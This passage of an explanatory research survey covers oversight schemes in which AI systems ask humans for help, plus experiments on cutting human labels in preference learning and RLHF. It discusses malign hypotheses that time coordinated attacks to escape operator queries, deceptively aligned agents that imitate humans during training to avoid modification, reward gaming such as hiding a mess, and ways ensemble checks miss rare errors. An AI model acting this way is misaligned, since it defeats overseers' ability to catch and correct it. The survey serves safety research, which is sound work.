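They also disagreed about when malign models would strike. Christiano argued that if operators can make a billion queries and there are two billion competent malign models, some of those models will find good opportunities when nobody asks. Cohen replied that spreading out the attacks would help the group, but each model would prefer the most valuable moments. Many would then strike together, and a single query could expose them all. Christiano thought that a moment when the operators are almost certain to ask is a bad time to attack, however valuable it looks.

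Christiano's second doubt was about computation. Training a neural network is more like searching for one good hypothesis than keeping a weighted list, and an efficient system would probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running enough of them to detect disagreements could multiply the computation required by ε/δ. Kosoy expected that efficient algorithms could consider several plausible hypotheses, since a malign hypothesis is an efficient algorithm that somehow represents both itself and the world it is attacking. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", doubted that ordinary neural network training could supply the several top models Cohen's method needs, and Cohen claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

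Finally, Christiano worried that waiting for an answer may be unsafe if all the well-behaved systems in the world stop to ask at the same time. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, instead of trillions of robots that might all need help at once.

### Whether malign hypotheses are plausible

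The size of ε/δ depends on an argument Christiano made in 2016. Intelligent beings in some simple hypothetical universe might realize that a predictor elsewhere is using their universe as a possible explanation of its data. They could output data that match human behavior until the predictor relies on their universe for its predictions, then insert well-timed errors that serve their interests. If their universe is simple enough to describe, the predictor might give it substantial weight as a hypothesis.

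In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) tried to refute this argument and five others that an advanced imitator of humans would probably cause human extinction. They start by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human.

Cohen and Hutter respond to Christiano's argument by pointing out that the beings have to choose which world to imitate. If they choose at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit, then the hypothesis that the predictor's data come from a random world of that kind should be simpler, because it leaves out the beings. Cohen and Hutter add that if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

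The weak point is the claim that leaving out the beings makes the hypothesis shorter. Christiano's 2021 reply about programs that generate other programs applies here too. Defining an "important and exploitable" world directly might take many bits, but a simple universe could produce beings who work out the definition for themselves. He also wrote in 2021 that he didn't think people should draw the same conclusion about their own world, because even if the simplest algorithm that predicts well reasons about which parts of reality matter, that is no evidence that reality itself works that way.

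Cohen and Hutter give a more concrete reply to the argument about deceptive alignment. The argument is that a neural network could contain an agent that imitates humans during training only so that training will leave it unchanged. But during training, the agent's only useful work is to pass on the output of whatever part of the network actually imitates humans. A fixed connection could do this equally well, so they expect training to replace the agent with one. Because this reply depends on how networks change during training, it would not help against a malign hypothesis in an idealized Bayesian predictor.

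Nobody has measured ε or δ, and Kosoy's bound depends heavily on them. If malign hypotheses have the same total weight as the true one, 2^-20, the bound is about 21 queries. If they have 2^100 times its weight, the bound is about 10^30. The bound also covers only malign errors, since Kosoy assumed that other errors are safe, whereas Christiano's bad days include ordinary mistakes.

### Asking for help without a list of hypotheses

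All of these methods compare individual hypotheses and ask as often as they need to before acting. Christiano's original problem allows neither, because its predictor is opaque and it permits only one query a day.

*Teaching a black-box learner* (2019) does address opacity. It considers a teacher who knows the right answers and wants to teach them with as few examples as possible, but knows nothing about the learner's hypotheses. Without interacting with the learner, the teacher can do no better than give random examples, but with interaction, the teacher can efficiently find a set of examples that is provably close to the best possible. This suggests that operators should be able to learn a lot from how an opaque predictor responds. The problem is different, though, because the teacher already knows the answers, while Christiano's operators have to get every answer from a human.

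Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoided Bayesian inference because it is often too hard to compute. Their agent tries to avoid irreparable mistakes and can ask a mentor what to do. They first proved that this goal is impossible in general if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls toward zero. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Christiano's models with their separate exceptions create the same difficulty.

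The agent can succeed if we also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are not catastrophic, and that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but it asks for help when the current situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. Over time, the rate at which it asks for help and its added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both go to zero.

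This can take a very long time when situations have many features. The bound on queries over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 queries if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many possible states.

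Operators could use the test for unfamiliar situations with an opaque predictor, because it only requires measuring how far a new question is from old ones, but the rest of the algorithm still keeps a weight for each policy in a list. The assumption about similar situations also excludes some of the errors that worried Christiano most. For example, a frozen asset that looks like a hundred others would pass the test as familiar, and the trading program would buy it without asking.

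## Proposals and experiments on using fewer human labels

Christiano also treated the shortage of human answers as an engineering problem of learning as much as possible from each label, without any guarantee about the worst case. In *Efficient feedback*, he explained why this is harder for the systems he had in mind than for an image classifier. Feedback on what a system does is much harder to reuse than labels for photographs. Once people have labeled a set of photographs, researchers can train any number of classifiers on it, because the right label for a photograph doesn't depend on the classifier.

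His example is a program that answers questions. Developers could train it on a database of human answers, but then every answer that differs from the human one counts as equally wrong, unless they add a measure of similarity. The program also learns to answer as a person would even when it has a better option, such as stiff but clear language or admitting that it doesn't know a common-sense fact. In a long conversation, its mistakes may lead users to say things that people rarely say to each other, and the database won't cover those.

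Alternatively, the program can give its own answers and a human can score them. But the scores apply only to those answers, and a different program, or the same program after more training, would give different ones. A system that acts in the world also affects which situations it faces next. Developers therefore have to keep collecting feedback during training, and collect it again for each new system. Counterfactual oversight thus requires a lot of human feedback, and Christiano thought this was already holding back research on other topics, such as training systems to explain their own behavior.

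Christiano suggested training a second model, an evaluator, to predict human ratings and supply them to the question-answering program while both continue to learn. The evaluator could predict scores or predict which of two answers a human would prefer. Comparisons still work as the program improves, whereas people would have to keep adjusting what a given score means. He also proposed using active learning and semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Both were standard research topics, but researchers usually assumed that ordinary labelled data were scarce. Christiano expected such data to be plentiful and feedback on the system's own behavior to be scarce.

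### Learning from a few rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In the semi-supervised version, the system never sees its reward for many episodes, or runs of the task, but developers evaluate it on all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented this as a way to study "scalable oversight", which means keeping a system's behavior safe when its true objective takes too many resources to check often. Christiano co-wrote the paper, and its discussion of the topic draws heavily on one of his informal essays.

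Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that cleans an office. The true reward might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, which nobody has time to do after every cleaning. The robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection well, and later that checking for visible dirt is a quicker and still useful substitute. They expected such a robot not to hide a mess under the rug, because that would only break the connection between the user's reaction and the true reward. This works only if somebody looks under the rug often enough for the robot to learn that a mess there matters.

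The system can be shown the rewards for random episodes, or it can request them for the episodes it would learn most from. Amodei and colleagues found the second version more interesting. In both versions, the system has to beat a simple baseline that ignores the unlabelled episodes and learns slowly from the rest. Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with easy control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the reward in a random 10% of episodes. They proposed moving next to Atari games, where a system might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen requests, for example about the moments when enemy ships blow up. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, choosing which labels to acquire during reinforcement learning.

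### Preparing for tomorrow's data

Counterfactual oversight also requires a human to be available while the system runs. In Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano asked whether people could do all their labelling in the morning and leave the system alone for the rest of the day. This is difficult because today's situations differ from the ones in the training data, at least in their date.

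Christiano's scheme starts with an actor, which predicts what action a human would recommend, and a distinguisher, which estimates whether an observation comes from the training data or from live operation. If the distinguisher is more than 99% sure that an observation is live, the system stops and warns the user. This is safe but not very useful, because any live observation that includes a calendar would stop the system.

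Christiano therefore added a synthesizer, which tries to produce observations that the distinguisher will mistake for live ones from the coming day. People can label these in the morning, before the real ones arrive. The synthesizer can't fake some details in advance, so a censor removes them from the live data. Suppose the pope publishes a message every morning with the date and a cryptographic signature. The synthesizer could adapt yesterday's message but not forge today's signature, so the censor would hide it. The censor must remove as little as possible while leaving the distinguisher at least 1% unsure.

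Christiano called the scheme "not very good", but thought it was good enough to suggest that the obstacle was practical rather than a provable impossibility. He did not know whether a synthesizer could anticipate the next day's data. If it couldn't, the censor might have to hide information the actor needs. The scheme also affects the timing of human labeling more than the amount.

### The 2017 preference experiments

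The learned evaluator was the first of these ideas to be tested on a large scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward. While a human compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip in which the agent did better, a reward model learned to predict these choices and the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward.

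The reward model assigns each clip a total reward. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the human prefers the first clip is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 for the first clip gives about 73%. Training reduces the log loss of these predictions. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

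With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. With 5,500 per game, they learned a lot in most of the seven Atari games and matched or outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning in some, but they never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. This is a large reduction, but Christiano's original problem allows feedback on only 0.001% of questions.

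Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by training three reward predictors on different random samples of the human answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, used each predictor to estimate which clip the human would prefer, and sent the human the pairs on which the estimates varied most. This method is practical for opaque predictors because it uses only their outputs.

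To test whether choosing pairs by disagreement helped, they also trained with pairs picked at random. They used synthetic labels calculated from the true reward, with 700 labels and five runs for each robotics task and 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game, and averaged the results over the runs. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. They described their method as a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be to the agent, which they left to later work. Disagreement alone is a poor guide to usefulness, because predictors can disagree strongly about clips that have little effect on what the agent should do.

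Another test supports the claim in *Efficient feedback* that people can't supply all the feedback in advance. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and some agents behaved bizarrely. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long volleys.

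Labels were also cheap in these experiments, so there was little left to gain from reducing their number further. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labor at the US minimum wage. Using fewer labels matters more when experts have to provide them or when they take a long time to produce.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers now use much the same method on language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

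Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report one of the largest gains in efficiency. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on up to 200,000 prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, making 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicted the preferred answer in each pair, and the system requested a judgment on the pair where the predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

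With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method performed as well as a standard one did with 200,000. However, the standard method collects all its comparisons on answers from the original model, while the new one updates both models as labels arrive and makes a small change to the training rule that prevents performance from collapsing. A third method has the same advantages but picks two of the 16 answers at random to compare, so it provides a better test of choosing by variance. Choosing by variance beat that method too, but Asghari and colleagues give the tenfold figure only for all the changes combined. They also project a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels by extending the standard method's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as it used in the experiment.

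The experiment simulated all human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The system requested a label for every prompt it used, so it chose which answers to compare but not which prompts to have labelled. Christiano's problem is about choosing prompts, which Asghari and colleagues list as future work.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which preference pairs to label instead of picking them at random. The researchers tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 preference pairs in each setting. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. AI judges again replaced human raters. When GPT-5 was the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on random pairs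 beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for one trained on chosen pairs. For a smaller Qwen model on a harmlessness task, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the win rates were 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with chosen pairs.

Active choice did help Gemma-2B, a fragile model. On the harmlessness task, random choice reduced its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active choice left it almost unchanged. Each average comes from only three runs, and the results with random choice varied greatly between runs.

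Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from a modern language model are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn most of what it needs from a random sample. Their selection rule may also be part of the explanation. It picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in predicted reward. A large gap means the model already clearly predicts which answer is better, so it learns much from the label only if that prediction is wrong. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for pairs on which predictions disagreed. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends comparing answers with moderate differences in reward and covering a wide range of cases, and reports better results than other selection methods on several open models. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule and that larger models might behave differently.

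Choosing which examples to label can also help outside preference comparisons. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) applies this to models that score each step of a solution. Training on 256,000 chosen examples gave consistently better results than training on 256,000 random ones from a pool of over a million, with the same annotator labelling both sets.

Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on who supplies the labels. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, one round of labelling and training took about 9 seconds with random choice and 181 seconds with active choice. *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues that good human labels usually cost far more than the computing needed to choose them. That argument is reasonable when the labels come from doctors or lawyers, but only if the selection rule does better than random choice.

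*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Google Research, August 2025) reports that a project replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels. The project collected the expert labels over five or six rounds, concentrating on cases near the classifier's decision boundary. Agreement with experts rose by 55–65% for a model with 3.25 billion parameters. That comparison used roughly 220 to 400 times fewer labels, and the 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to the largest reduction in production systems. Because the new labels were both better chosen and more accurate, the comparison can't show how well 450 expert labels on random cases would have done.

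### Looking for rare errors

All these experiments measure average performance for a given number of labels. Most developers want to know this average, but it is a poor guide to how often a system will have a bad day. Asghari and colleagues evaluated their models on 1,000 prompts. If a model gives a terrible answer to one prompt in 100,000, the test has only about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, and even then the win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. In Christiano's problem, a system with the same error rate would have a bad day about 63% of the time. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano lists as separate questions how few reward labels a system can manage with and whether learning systems can have worst-case guarantees.

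An ensemble doesn't close this gap. In the earlier example with 1,024 models, each model says "yes" to one question of its own, and only one model is right. Suppose the operators sample 100 of the models, the size of Asghari and colleagues' ensemble. There is only about a 10% chance that the sample includes the right model. If it doesn't, all 100 models give the same wrong answer to the question that matters, so the operators see no disagreement that would lead them to ask a human about it. With three models, as in the 2017 experiments, the chance is 0.3%. Real ensembles aren't random samples of every possible hypothesis. The 100 networks also share most of the reward model beneath them, so a mistake in the shared part could affect all their predictions in the same way.

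*Synthesizing training data* includes a more direct way to look for rare errors. The synthesizer would also earn a reward for inventing realistic situations that the actor handles badly, and people would label these situations before similar ones arose in practice. Christiano wanted to exclude cases that are simply hard, since training on them would achieve little. To identify such cases, the operators could ask a human whether the actor should be able to do better, or check whether it improves quickly after training on similar cases. He thought the synthesizer would not need to be much smarter than the actor, so the method might become practical as machine learning improved.

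A synthesizer could find errors that random sampling would take centuries to reach, provided there is some sign in advance that an error is likely. The actor might be visibly uncertain, or another model might detect the kind of case that causes errors. There is no such sign with the 1,024 models, so a synthesizer would still have to try their exceptional questions one by one.
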